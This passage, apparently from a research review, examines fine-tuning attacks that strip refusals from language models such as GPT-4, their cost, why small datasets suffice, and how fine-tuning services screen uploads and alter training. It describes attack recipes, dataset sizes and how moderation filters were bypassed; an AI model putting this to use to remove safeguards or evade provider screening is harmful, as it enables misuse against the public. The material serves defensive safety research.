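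The ten direct answers also suggest that GPT-4 did not just learn to reproduce Llama's answers. If it had, it would have given little useful information on subjects where Llama could not give much. Its answers on those subjects must have come mostly from its own pretraining. This argument depends on the answers being good, and the evidence for that is weak. The study counted a reply as a success if a human labeller thought it gave useful information, and nobody tested that information.

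Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, planted realistic mistakes in technical answers about hazardous chemistry and tested which grading methods detected them. An earlier study's checklist of technical terms detected 10.5% of the mistakes. Their own method, in which a strong model compares the answer with reference answers step by step, detected 50.9%. A labeller without training in the field could easily be misled by a plausible answer and miss as many mistakes as the checklist did.

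### Whether GPT-4 stayed as capable

To see what the tuning had done to the models' ordinary abilities, Zhan and colleagues ran five benchmarks before and after.

| Benchmark | GPT-4 before | GPT-4 after | GPT-3.5 Turbo before | GPT-3.5 Turbo after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.820 | 0.813 | 0.690 | 0.687 |
| AGIEval (entrance and professional exams) | 0.533 | 0.514 | 0.392 | 0.397 |
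| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 0.851 | 0.821 | 0.549 | 0.552 |
| TruthfulQA (informativeness only) | 0.985 | 0.996 | 0.956 | 0.998 |

According to the paper, the tuned GPT-4 nearly matches or even outperforms the original, but "nearly matches" is more accurate. GPT-4's scores fell on four of the five benchmarks, by 0.7 points on MMLU and by 3.0 on WinoGrande, the largest drop. Its score rose only on TruthfulQA, where the researchers measured whether an answer contained information but not whether it was true, because they expected the tuned models to be untruthful. A model that has stopped declining questions will do well on that measure almost by definition.

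Some of the scores deserve little weight. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 69% of the MMLU questions right but was marked correct on only 2% of the school mathematics problems, probably because the test asked for answers in a form that the model did not produce. If so, GPT-4's 0.37 and 0.35 are also poor measures of its mathematical ability. WinoGrande offers two options per question, so GPT-3.5 Turbo's 0.549 is not far above guessing. The table has no margins of error, and drops of about a point could be chance.

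The table shows that GPT-4's benchmark scores did not fall to the level of the model that wrote its training data. Zhan and colleagues did not run the uncensored Llama model on the same benchmarks, but Lermen and colleagues measured 0.63 on MMLU for their own 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model without refusals. If the model that wrote the answers was about that good, GPT-4 trained on answers from a model about 19 points below it and lost less than one point. By that measure, Llama was only slightly weaker than GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the evidence about training on a weaker model's data comes from GPT-4.

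Later studies have mostly found the same. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) trained newer commercial models with 100 harmful examples. Under their main attack, three of the four OpenAI models they tested on MMLU scored about as well as before, but GPT-4.1 mini lost accuracy under every variant they tried.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), a different team despite the similar name, found greater losses in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*. They tuned four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on harmful pairs, and with LoRA the models' average over four utility benchmarks fell from 74.7 to 68.5. The researchers attribute this drop to the models becoming slightly worse at following instructions. ChatGPT wrote the harmful answers and people checked them, so weak training data is not the obvious cause. QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the frozen parameters at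 lower precision, caused a similar drop, to 69.9. The four other fine-tuning methods tested on the same pairs left the average within about a point of its starting value.

*Token Buncher* (2025) offers a possible reason for the disagreement. In experiments on several models, it found a strict trade-off in training on written harmful answers. Forceful training removed refusals effectively but severely damaged the models' abilities, while gentle training preserved the abilities but left more refusals in place. The attack on GPT-4 removed refusals effectively and preserved abilities, which may be partly due to the model's size or the provider's default settings. This is one result on one model, so it doesn't show that fine-tuning attacks always leave a model useful.

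### The estimate of $245

Zhan and colleagues estimate that it would cost someone else under $245 to repeat the whole procedure with commercial services. The team did its own filtering by hand, and OpenAI had no public price for fine-tuning GPT-4 at the time.

| Step | How the cost arises | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the requests | One hour of student work at $17, scaled up to the full set | $135 |
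| Generating the answers | A rented GPU at $6.50 an hour | about $2 |
| Filtering 539 answers | A labelling company's price of $0.08 each | $43 |
| Fine-tuning GPT-4 | See below | $63.18 |

The first three items add up to the $180 the paper gives for the data. The paper does not list the $2 separately. That figure follows from the stated generation speed of 120 tokens per second, at which 539 answers of average length take about 20 minutes.

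The fine-tuning charge depends on the number of tokens, the price per token and the number of passes through the data. OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates*, the announcement that opened the service, sets the price for GPT-3.5 Turbo at $0.008 per 1,000 tokens and gives an example in which three passes over 100,000 tokens cost $2.40. The same calculation for the 340 pairs is:

87.743 thousand tokens × 3 passes × $0.008 = $2.11

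This is within a cent of the $2.10 that Zhan and colleagues report for GPT-3.5 Turbo. They noted that generating text with GPT-4 cost about 30 times as much as with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and assumed the same ratio for fine-tuning. Thirty times $2.106 is $63.18, and adding the $180 for data brings the total to about $243.

Several of these inputs could be wrong without changing the conclusion much. If GPT-4 tuning had been twice as expensive as assumed, the total would have been about $306. The largest item, $135 for the requests, is too high for anyone who repeats the work. The student assistants needed an hour for their 78 requests, and the $135 comes from charging the AdvBench requests at the same rate, although AdvBench is public and free. (Scaling $17 by 598/78 gives $130, not $135.) Counting only the $17 for the students' hour lowers the total to about $125. The estimate leaves out the time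 six researchers spent working out the method.

Either way, money was no obstacle, and how the cost was divided may matter more to a provider than the total. The paper estimates that about a quarter of it went to fine-tuning, the only step the provider controls. Raising the price of fine-tuning would drive away other customers long before it deterred an attacker. After the team disclosed its results, OpenAI added mitigations, and *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023) reported in December that the filter on GPT-4 fine-tuning blocked the harmful datasets tested in that study.

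### Does the strength of the answer-writing model matter?

Zhan and colleagues used only one model to write the training answers. Their result shows that a weaker model's answers can be good enough to remove GPT-4's refusals, at least after a person has selected the harmful ones. It doesn't show whether the writing model's strength matters, because they didn't compare it with a stronger or weaker one.

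A proper test would have several models of different strength answer the same requests. It would apply the same filter to every set of answers and keep only the requests for which every model produced a usable answer, so that the sets are equal in size and subject. It would then fine-tune a separate copy of one target model on each set and compare the copies' refusals, the quality of their harmful answers and their scores on utility benchmarks. The datasets should be small, perhaps ten or twenty pairs, because with hundreds of pairs nearly every target ends up close to 100%, which would hide any difference between the writers.

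There appears to be no published study of this kind as of October 2026. Several come near it.

Zhang and colleagues used 390 requests in 13 categories, with answers by ChatGPT, and also ran the attack with the 100 pairs of Yang and colleagues. They conclude that the size and the quality of a dataset both matter. But their set is almost four times as large as the other and has a different writer and different requests, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these differences. Within their own dataset, the target model mattered far more than the number of pairs when they fine-tuned with LoRA. Thirteen pairs, one per category, were enough to make three of the four targets much less safe, but Google's Gemma 2 withstood this form of fine-tuning even with all 390.

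Murphy and colleagues attacked many commercial models, including GPT-4, GPT-4.1 and several versions of Gemini. They could have varied the answers across these attacks, but they relied mainly on a single dataset, which they list as a limitation.

Much of the effect may also have little to do with who wrote the answers. Zhan and colleagues did not fine-tune GPT-4 on harmless data for comparison, as Qi and colleagues had done with GPT-3.5 Turbo. *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* reports that fine-tuning on harmless datasets raised GPT-4's average harm grade on AdvBench from 1.07 to 4.6 out of 5. The 94.9% is a different measure, so this result doesn't show how much of it harmless data would have produced. But if data with no harmful answers can have that much effect, whether a model refuses probably doesn't depend on how skillfully the harmful answers are written.

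Training on a weaker model's answers may also lower the quality of the tuned model's writing. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), a study of whether models will try to persuade people of harmful things, needed versions of commercial models that did not refuse but were otherwise unchanged. Its researchers worried that answers from a much weaker model, which earlier work had used for training, would pass on their style and lower quality. This could produce a model that would argue for anything but argue badly. They devised a procedure to avoid this and report that it kept the quality of the replies close to the original. Their worry is sensible, though they support it with reasoning and not with a measured comparison. The benchmarks that Zhan and colleagues used might not detect this problem, because most have short answers that are right or wrong. A tuned GPT-4 could do as well on MMLU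 as before and still have picked up some of Llama's writing habits.

Related evidence comes from safety training, where developers who teach a model to refuse often add examples of compliance with harmless requests so that it does not start refusing everything. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two sources of those compliant answers for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. They were an existing public dataset and the model itself, with a check on each answer. With the model's own answers, the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests in the XSTest benchmark that it wrongly refused fell from 15.2% to 5.2% under one training schedule and from 25.2% to 4.4% under another, but unsafe replies rose modestly.

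The source of the answers can therefore matter a great deal, even for something as simple as whether a model refuses. Here, though, the answers helped because the target model wrote them, which is a separate matter from how strong the writer is. A model may learn more readily from text that resembles what it would have written anyway. Yang and colleagues had a similar idea when they preferred a model's predictable prose to that of human writers. If resemblance is what matters, a stronger model could be a worse source of answers than a weaker one whose style is closer to the target's.

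The clearest evidence that the answer-writing model's strength matters comes from Kaunismaa and colleagues, who varied that model to study competence rather than the removal of refusals. They started with open-weight models that already did not refuse and found that training on a stronger model's answers made them more competent in a hazardous area of chemistry. Training Llama 3.3 70B on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet closed 38.8% of the gap between the two models' performance. Training it on answers from the newer Claude 4 Opus closed 71.1% of the same gap, and each new release in the OpenAI and Anthropic model families brought a further improvement. The weak models gained little or got worse when they trained on answers they had written themselves.

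These experiments used thousands of examples, while Zhan and colleagues needed a few dozen. The difference fits the rest of the evidence. A model can learn chemistry only from a writer who knows chemistry, and it needs a lot of text to do so. GPT-4 already knew more than the uncensored Llama model about most of the subjects of the 59 requests, so it didn't have to learn about them from Llama. It only had to stop refusing, and an average of 258 tokens on each of 34 forbidden requests was very nearly enough to train it to do that.

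## 2024: why a small dataset from a weaker model is enough

Most explanations of these results distinguish a model's willingness to answer harmful requests from its knowledge of the subject. On this view, fine-tuning on examples of compliance changes whether the model answers, while the content of its answers still comes from its own pretraining. If so, the model that writes the examples only has to demonstrate compliance and can have much less knowledge than the target.

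### Four predictions

If this account is right, a few examples should be enough, because every training pair teaches the same simple change from declining to answering. The October 2023 results, with 10 to 100 examples, fit this, as do results from newer models. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026; a different team from the one behind *The Art of (Mis)alignment*) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 100 harmful pairs, which raised its attack success rate from 1.5% to 95.5%. Training on about 7,500 mathematics problems, some 75 times as many examples, raised it only to 7.6%, so the amount of training can't explain the difference.

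Compliance should also spread to subjects that the training examples leave out, since the target model doesn't learn its subject matter from them. Yang and colleagues saw this in 2023, and Lermen and colleagues saw a weaker version with copyright requests. In *Learning to Stay Safe*, Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) fine-tuned five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on harmful examples and tested them on five safety benchmarks. The average harm score was between 0.75 and 0.85 on three benchmarks, but only 0.41 and 0.31 on the other two. Those two may contain milder questions, or compliance may have spread to them less completely. Models tuned with the researchers' safeguard scored about 0.02 on the same two benchmarks, so compliance did spread to them.

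Fine-tuning should preserve a model's ordinary abilities if the examples don't change what it knows, and it mostly does. GPT-4 lost less than a point on MMLU, though some smaller models lost more.

The last prediction, that the target does not inherit the answer-writing model's ignorance, has the least evidence. The tuned GPT-4 answered some requests that were probably beyond the uncensored Llama model, but nobody checked those answers. A direct test would check whether the tuned target repeats the answer-writing model's mistakes on subjects the target knows. None of the studies discussed so far did this. The best available evidence is indirect and comes from experiments that removed refusals without any written answers.

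### Safety training mostly changes the first few words

The willingness account doesn't by itself explain why refusals disappear so fast. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that this happens because safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply, which they call shallow safety alignment. Xiangyu Qi also led the October 2023 study of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2.

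Refusals usually begin with the same few words. On the 330 test requests from the 2023 study, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with one of two stock phrases 96.1% of the time, and a Gemma model from Google opened with a single phrase 96.7% of the time. The researchers then took the pretrained versions of both models, which had no safety training, and forced their replies to begin with a refusal phrase. The share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama 2, depending on the phrase, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma. Pretraining had already made instructions unlikely to follow a refusal phrase. Safety training can therefore get most of its effect by making the model more likely to open with such a phrase, without changing how it continues from there.

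The researchers compared the safety-trained and pretrained versions token by token on harmful answers. The KL divergence between them, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones. They attribute this to the usual training, which does little to change the model's behaviour on later tokens. People who write example refusals don't begin with half a harmful answer. In RLHF, a model that always opens with an apology almost never produces a harmful continuation, so the reward model has almost none to penalise.

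The model can therefore still produce the rest of a harmful answer. Without any change to its parameters, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 56.1% when given the first 20.

The same unevenness appeared when they fine-tuned the model on the 100 harmful examples from 2023. The training loss, the negative logarithm that fine-tuning minimises, was much higher for the first few tokens of each answer than for the rest, so the first updates mostly changed how replies begin. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The lower loss on later tokens matters for the question of knowledge because it shows that, before any harmful training, the safety-trained model already predicted the body of these answers much better than their openings.

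#### The marmalade assistant again

A small calculation with invented probabilities shows how much can depend on the opening. Suppose that the cookery assistant from the first section, asked for the neighbour's secret recipe, starts its reply with either an apology or an answer. After an answer opening, it gives the recipe with probability 0.9. After an apology, it gives the recipe anyway with probability 0.02. If p is the probability of an answer opening, then:

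P(recipe) = p × 0.9 + (1 − p) × 0.02

A language model gives each candidate token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If a response can open only with an answer or an apology, the probability that it opens with an answer is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g)), where g is the answer opening's score minus the apology's. Suppose fine-tuning changes only g.

| Score difference g | Probability of an answer opening | Probability that the user gets the recipe |
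|---|---|---|
| −4.6 (before tuning) | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| −2 | 11.9% | 12.5% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 46.0% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 79.5% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 85.8% |

Changing only g has taken the assistant from almost always keeping the secret to usually giving it away. The 0.9, which represents what the assistant knows about marmalade, stayed the same. If the recipe had been missing from its pretraining, no value of g would have produced it.

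If the model refuses all harmful requests in the same way, fine-tuning it on examples about one subject could also change whether it refuses requests about others. That would explain why a small number of examples is enough and why the effect spreads to other subjects.

Suppose safety training had also given the assistant a 10% chance of breaking off and refusing at each of 20 later points in the reply. The chance of getting the recipe after an answer opening would fall from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.9²⁰, or about 0.11. Even with g at 3, the user would get the recipe only about 10.5% of the time. To remove this added protection, fine-tuning would have to change the probabilities at those 20 points too.

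#### Testing the idea by changing the training

Qi and colleagues tested how much the opening of an answer matters by penalising changes to the first five tokens much more heavily than changes to the rest. After fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples with this penalty, the attack success rate was 4.6% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Gemma, compared with 88.9% and 81.6% under ordinary fine-tuning. Both models were trained on the same harmful answers in full, but they mostly kept refusing when the training could not change their openings much. This is strong evidence that, at least for these two models, the attack works mainly by changing how answers begin.

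They also tried to make safety training deeper by using example replies that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the resulting model continued it in only 2.8% of cases. It also lost less of its safety when they fine-tuned it on harmless data. Fine-tuning on harmful data still made it unsafe, although in several cases the attack succeeded less often than on the original model. Shallow safety training therefore helps explain why the attack is so quick, but a model with deeper refusals can still lose them, because fine-tuning on harmful examples trains the model on every token of the answer.

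Ordinary methods still have this problem. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a standard form of preference training with a version that presents its examples in stages. It measured how strongly each method suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens. The average was 3.3 for the standard method and 9.0 for the staged one.

### The refusal feature

Researchers also looked for refusal in the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that represent each token while the model processes a request. Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction, a pattern across those numbers that can be present more or less strongly.

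Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found such a direction for refusal in 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. When they suppressed it, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests, and there was little effect on other abilities. Strengthening the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

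Nobody had to write harmful answers for this experiment, so whatever the altered models then explained came from their own training. This is the clearest evidence for treating a model's willingness to answer as separate from its knowledge. It shows that a model can start complying without learning anything from an answer-writing model. Because the experiment didn't use one, it doesn't settle whether a target inherits that model's mistakes.

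The effect was stronger in some models than in others. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, the altered Qwen models fulfilled about 80%, but the altered Llama 2 models fulfilled only 4% to 23% when Meta's default safety instructions preceded the request. So a single direction can't account for everything that makes a model refuse.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) examined 11 sets of requests that a model might decline, including requests for help with crime, requests too vague to answer and requests for things a language model cannot do. Each set had its own direction. The cosine similarity between two directions, which is 1 if identical and 0 if perpendicular, was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Yet strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of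 direction mainly affected how the model phrased its refusal. Suppressing the safety direction left 30% to 50% of the other kinds of refusal in place. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, also cites 2025 work that found families of directions able to control refusal.

The "single direction" account was therefore too simple, but these corrections only slightly weaken the explanation of fine-tuning attacks. Training still has to find only a few directions out of the very large number possible in a model.

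#### Recognising harm without refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that models fine-tuned to accept harmful instructions mostly still register that the requests are harmful. In three open-weight models, they located one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. They gave the models harmless requests, each followed by a question about whether the request could cause harm. Strengthening the harmfulness direction made the models answer that it could. Strengthening the refusal direction made them refuse ordinary requests but did not change their judgement of harm. In the fine-tuned models, the internal representation of harmfulness had barely changed.

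Other teams have found much the same separation. *HARC* (2026) reports it in five model families, and in Llama 3.1 8B the two directions differ most in the late layers. Goel and colleagues trained a simple classifier on activations from before the first token of the reply. When they compared a harmful request with a harmless one, the classifier scored the harmful one higher more than 90% of the time. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), the internal signal of harm gets stronger as a harmful reply goes on.

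A model can thus represent a request as harmful and still answer it, as one would expect if fine-tuning changed its willingness to comply. But these activations are evidence only about whether the model recognizes harm. They don't show whether it can give competent harmful instructions.

### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, studied the parameters themselves. They took four open-weight chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, moved the parameters a chosen distance in a random direction, and measured how often the changed model complied with harmful requests. In symbols, they plotted

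f(α) = S(θ + α·d)

where θ is the original set of parameters, d the direction, α the distance and S the attack success rate.

Near the original model, S hardly changed, but beyond a certain distance it rose sharply, almost like a step. The researchers call the flat region the safety basin, and all four models had one. General ability was highest at the original parameters and declined gradually with distance, so some models outside the basin no longer refuse but still write fluent answers, which is what an attacker needs.

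Each pass of fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples moved Llama-2-7B-Chat further from its starting point, until it left the basin and complied with 95.4% of the AdvBench requests. When the researchers mixed in 100 examples of safe behaviour, the model stayed in the basin and complied with 0.2%.

The width of the flat basin is a poor guide to how much harmful training a model can withstand, because the plots show it only in random directions and fine-tuning does not move at random. In a space with billions of dimensions, a random step moves very little along any particular small set of directions. If refusal depends on only a few directions, random changes will nearly always leave it intact, while training on harmful answers moves the model directly along them. This would explain why fine-tuning breaks refusals so easily despite the flat basin. The basin also explains why refusals can vanish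 suddenly while other abilities decline slowly.

### How harmless data reaches the same place

Harmless data has no obvious reason to push at those directions, yet it too can weaken refusals. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a mathematical account. For a small change Δθ in the parameters, they approximate the loss of safety as

damage ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

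Here F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the model's safe behaviour is to a change in each direction. They assume that F is large in a few directions and close to zero in the rest, so a random update would do almost no damage.

Training on a subject such as mathematics may also begin by avoiding the sensitive directions. However, the best direction for learning mathematics changes as the parameters change, and under the paper's conditions this bends the path towards the sensitive directions. The distance moved along them grows at least as fast as the square of training time t, and the damage grows with the square of that distance, so the damage grows at least as fast as t⁴. At a rate of t⁴, doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. The proof covers only the early part of training and, in its simplest form, assumes that the model starts with perfect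 safety behaviour. The result is more useful for explaining why safety can seem fine for a while and then fail quickly than for predicting when it will fail.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured these sensitivities. They agree that safety depends on few directions, but they found that safety training had made the model about 100 times less sensitive across most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then increased the sensitivity of one component in the last layer by a factor of 11.2 for refusals and only 1.2 for science questions. Nobody has yet reconciled these results with those of Springer and colleagues, who attribute the weakness to sharp curvature that exists before fine-tuning starts. Guo and colleagues find that much of it appears during fine-tuning, close to the output.

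The behavioural results also differ. Guo and colleagues report attack success rates of up to 85.7% after training on 100 harmless examples, while Zhang and colleagues found a rate of 7.6% after training on thousands of mathematics problems. The two studies used different datasets, and Guo and colleagues apparently did the safety training for some of their models themselves, which may have been easier to undo than Meta's.

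### Forgetting, overfitting and conflict

Guo and colleagues followed the signals for refusal and compliance through the layers of a model tuned on harmless data. The refusal signal still grew towards the output, but the compliance signal grew earlier and ended up higher. A few safety examples restored the refusals. This is evidence against the October 2023 study's suggestion that a model might forget its safety training while learning something new, if forgetting means that the training leaves no trace.

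Guo and colleagues also forced the tuned models' replies to begin with a refusal, which halved the attack success rate, and they take this as another sign that the safety training survived. But a refusal opening also made the pretrained models that Qi and colleagues tested much safer, and those models had no safety training. The internal signals are better evidence, as is Zhao and colleagues' finding that models tuned to accept harmful requests still represent them as harmful.

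The tuned models comply with requests on subjects absent from the training data, which is evidence against overfitting as another possible explanation. A model trained many times on a few dozen pairs may memorise them, but if it had only done that, it would do badly on new requests. Most of the change also happened within six updates in Qi and colleagues' experiment, and protecting the first five tokens prevented most of it even though the model could still learn the rest of each answer. Overfitting may still explain some of the lost ability in models that attackers overtrain.

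The third explanation is a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Harmful data clearly creates this conflict, because the examples show the model answering requests it had learned to decline. Whether harmless data also creates it is disputed. Zhang and colleagues compared gradients, the directions in which training examples push the parameters. Gradients from safety examples lay in a small set of directions, and gradients from ordinary tasks often pointed partly the opposite way. When the researchers removed the opposing part of the task gradients, the models kept nearly all of their refusals and still learned the task.

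Guo and colleagues conclude that conflict with safety can cause the damage but is not necessary for it. They selected the harmless examples with the most conflict, those with the least, and a random sample, and all three sets weakened refusals to a similar degree. Springer and colleagues' theory could explain both findings, because an example with no conflict at the start of training may develop one as the parameters change. Removing the opposing part at every update would then still help, while choosing the examples beforehand would not.

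In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that harmful and harmless data can both train the same shift from refusal to compliance. If they are right, the harmfulness of a dataset's content does not fully predict how the dataset will change a model, which is a problem for any provider that relies on inspecting customers' uploads.

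## 2023 to 2026: how fine-tuning services try to prevent it

Fine-tuning providers have controls at every stage, from deciding who may tune which models to monitoring how customers use the tuned models.

Relying on only one of these controls is risky. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) groups attacks and defences by whether they act before, during or after tuning, and tests them against one another. Defences from one stage rarely worked against attacks from another, and their success also depended on the model's architecture and safety training.

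Most of the experiments below used small open-weight models to imitate a fine-tuning service. The newest closed model tested was GPT-4.1, from April 2025, and the tests of OpenAI's own data checks date from late 2023. The experiments therefore don't show what OpenAI, Google or Amazon check today.

### Who may tune which model

The simplest control is to keep a model out of the fine-tuning service or open it only to approved users, as OpenAI still did with GPT-4 when Zhan and colleagues red-teamed it. This blocks everyone without approval, and the provider doesn't have to recognise harmful data. But it also excludes honest customers, and it doesn't stop an approved customer from misusing their access.

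A provider can set stricter checks for its stronger models. In December 2023, according to *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*, OpenAI's service trained GPT-3.5 on openly harmful examples but refused to train GPT-4 on the same data. Accepting more risk with the weaker model is defensible only if its harmful answers are much less useful than the stronger model's.

Services also limit the training settings customers can choose, which rules out some of the aggressive training that does extra damage. OpenAI's service for GPT-4.1 requires at least ten examples, but this minimum doesn't prevent an attack, since ten harmful examples were enough to remove the safety training from GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023.

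### Screening the uploaded data

OpenAI already screened training data when it opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning, but the screening flagged none of the 100 harmful examples that Qi and colleagues uploaded. The researchers then ran the same examples through other tools.

| Tool | Harmful requests flagged | Harmful answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's public moderation tool | 17% | 21% |
| Perspective API | 4% | 17% |
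| Detoxify, a classifier for toxic language | 6% | 27% |

The researchers' GPT-4 judge gave all 100 examples the worst grade, so OpenAI could have screened better in 2023 with a model it already had. Qi and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had set its deployed filter to flag very little.

A provider's response to flagged examples matters as much as how many it flags. If OpenAI had deleted every pair in which its public tool flagged the request or the answer, it would have removed between 21 and 38 pairs, depending on how many had both flagged. At least 62 would have remained, several times the number an attacker needs. Rejecting the whole dataset after one flag would have stopped the attack, even with this weak tool.

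However, such a strict rule would also turn away honest customers. If a filter wrongly flagged one harmless example in a thousand, a harmless dataset of 1,000 examples would have a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of passing without a flag, so the provider would reject about 63% of such customers. The provider could allow a few flags per dataset, which would weaken the check, or have a person review them, which would slow it down. The 100 examples in the test were all harmful, so the GPT-4 judge's perfect result doesn't show how often it would flag harmless ones.

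Screening also requires the provider to inspect data that may contain trade secrets or personal information. A hospital or law firm may object to that even if the filter makes no errors.

#### Two reports on GPT-4

Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publishing and expected it might add safeguards. Zhan and colleagues did the same with their results on GPT-4, and OpenAI responded with mitigations. When they ran their method again, the service filtered some harmful requests, which made the attack harder, but their own training examples still passed when they wrote their paper.

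*Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* describes a stricter filter, which rejected openly harmful datasets of 10 and 100 examples for GPT-4 and also blocked the dataset that Zhan and colleagues had used. OpenAI most likely tightened the filter between the two tests. A provider can easily block a dataset that researchers have disclosed, so the rejection of the other two datasets, which came from a different public source, is better evidence that the filter had improved in general.

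Other datasets in the same study got past it and weakened GPT-4's refusals. Later work found that screening the content of individual examples is not enough to keep a fine-tuned model safe.

#### Filtering by effect on the model

Another approach is to judge a training example by its effect on the model, regardless of how its content looks. *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that does this for fine-tuning services.

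The provider first tunes the model on the full dataset and tests its safety. If the model passes, the customer gets it and nothing more happens. If it fails, the provider goes back to the original model and gives each training example a harm score. Ideally, it would find this score by training once with the example and once without it, but a dataset of 1,100 examples would then need 1,101 training runs. The researchers approximate the result with gradients:

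h(x) = g(x) · ∇S

Here g(x) is the gradient of the training loss for example x, and training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. S measures how much more likely the model is to begin its reply to a harmful test request with a refusal than with compliance, and ∇S is the direction in which S increases fastest. A large positive h means training on the example would make the model less likely to refuse.

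In an invented model with two parameters, only the first affects refusals, so ∇S = (1, 0). A mathematics example with gradient (0.1, 3) changes the model a lot but has a harm score of only 0.1. A harmful example with gradient (2, 0.5) changes it less but scores 2. This scoring relies on the idea, from research on refusal directions, that safety depends on relatively few directions.

The provider then removes the examples with the highest scores, choosing the cut-off based on the shape of the score distribution. It fine-tunes a fresh copy of the model on the rest and tests its safety and its performance on the customer's task. If either is too low, the provider moves the cut-off and tries again, and after a set number of failures it rejects the job.

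Hu and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with 1,000 chat-summarisation examples and 100 harmful examples. The harmful examples came either from a set of direct, openly harmful answers or from milder red-teaming data. Before fine-tuning, the model's attack success rate was 4%.

| Defence | Openly harmful examples | Milder examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 16% |
| Filter using OpenAI's moderation tool | 75% | 21% |
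| Filter using Llama Guard | 7% | 11% |
| Adding safety examples | 93% | 0% |
| Gradient-based filter | 1% | 6% |

None of these defences changed the quality of the summaries much. The gradient-based filter did best on the openly harmful data, but Llama Guard, a much simpler content filter, came close. This is useful to providers because much of the weakness of content screening in the 2023 tests came from the screening tools. The gradient-based filter had a clearer advantage on data without openly harmful content, where it reduced the attack success rate from 75% to 1%.

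The filtering also worked on three other models and with four other customer tasks, where the attack's success rate was at most 5%. It was less effective when most of the dataset was harmful. With 90% harmful data, one round reduced the success rate only from 97% to 95%, and a second round reduced it to 25%. A model that still complies with a quarter of harmful requests should fail the provider's safety test, so the service would not release it.

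If an honest customer's model passes, the job needs almost no extra computing. If the model fails, scoring the examples takes about as long as one pass through the data, which the researchers put at 25% extra for a job of four passes. That figure excludes the second tuning run, which brings the total to slightly more than twice the original computing. Some harmless datasets will also require this extra computing, because they can weaken refusals enough for the model to fail a test.

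### Changing the training

A provider can also accept the dataset and train on it differently. The easiest change is to add safety examples (harmful requests paired with refusals) to every dataset a customer uploads. Qi and colleagues tried this on GPT-3.5 Turbo with their harmful examples, with the ten examples that train obedience, and with Alpaca's harmless instructions. The table gives harmfulness rates, with the number of added safety examples in brackets.

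| Customer's data | Before tuning | No safety examples | Few | More | Most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 72.1% (10) | 26.4% (50) | 23.0% (100) |
| 10 obedience examples | 0% | 87.3% | 43.3% (3) | 40.0% (5) | 13.0% (10) |
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 21.8% (250) | 19.7% (500) | 22.1% (1,000) |

Adding 100 safety examples to 100 harmful ones prevented about three quarters of the damage, but the model still gave fully harmful replies to about 76 of the 330 test requests, compared with about 6 before tuning. The second 50 safety examples helped much less than the first 50, and when the model was tuned on Alpaca, the largest number of safety examples worked no better than the smallest. The researchers attribute the remaining gap to the difference between RLHF, which made the original model safe, and simple training on example refusals.

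Results elsewhere vary widely. In the experiments on the safety basin, 100 safe examples kept Llama 2's attack success rate at 0.2%, while in the test by Hu and colleagues, the same type of defence left Llama 3.1's rate at 93% on openly harmful data. The studies used different models, harmful examples and proportions of safety data, so it is hard to say which of these explains the gap. Mixing in safety data therefore can't replace testing the finished model. The right amount is also hard to set in advance, because the provider doesn't know how many harmful examples a dataset contains.

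#### Holding the model back on risky examples

Regularisation, a stronger intervention, adds a penalty for moving away from the original model. A heavy penalty protects refusals but also keeps honest customers from teaching the model their task. Goel and colleagues tried to avoid this by varying the penalty with the apparent risk of the data.

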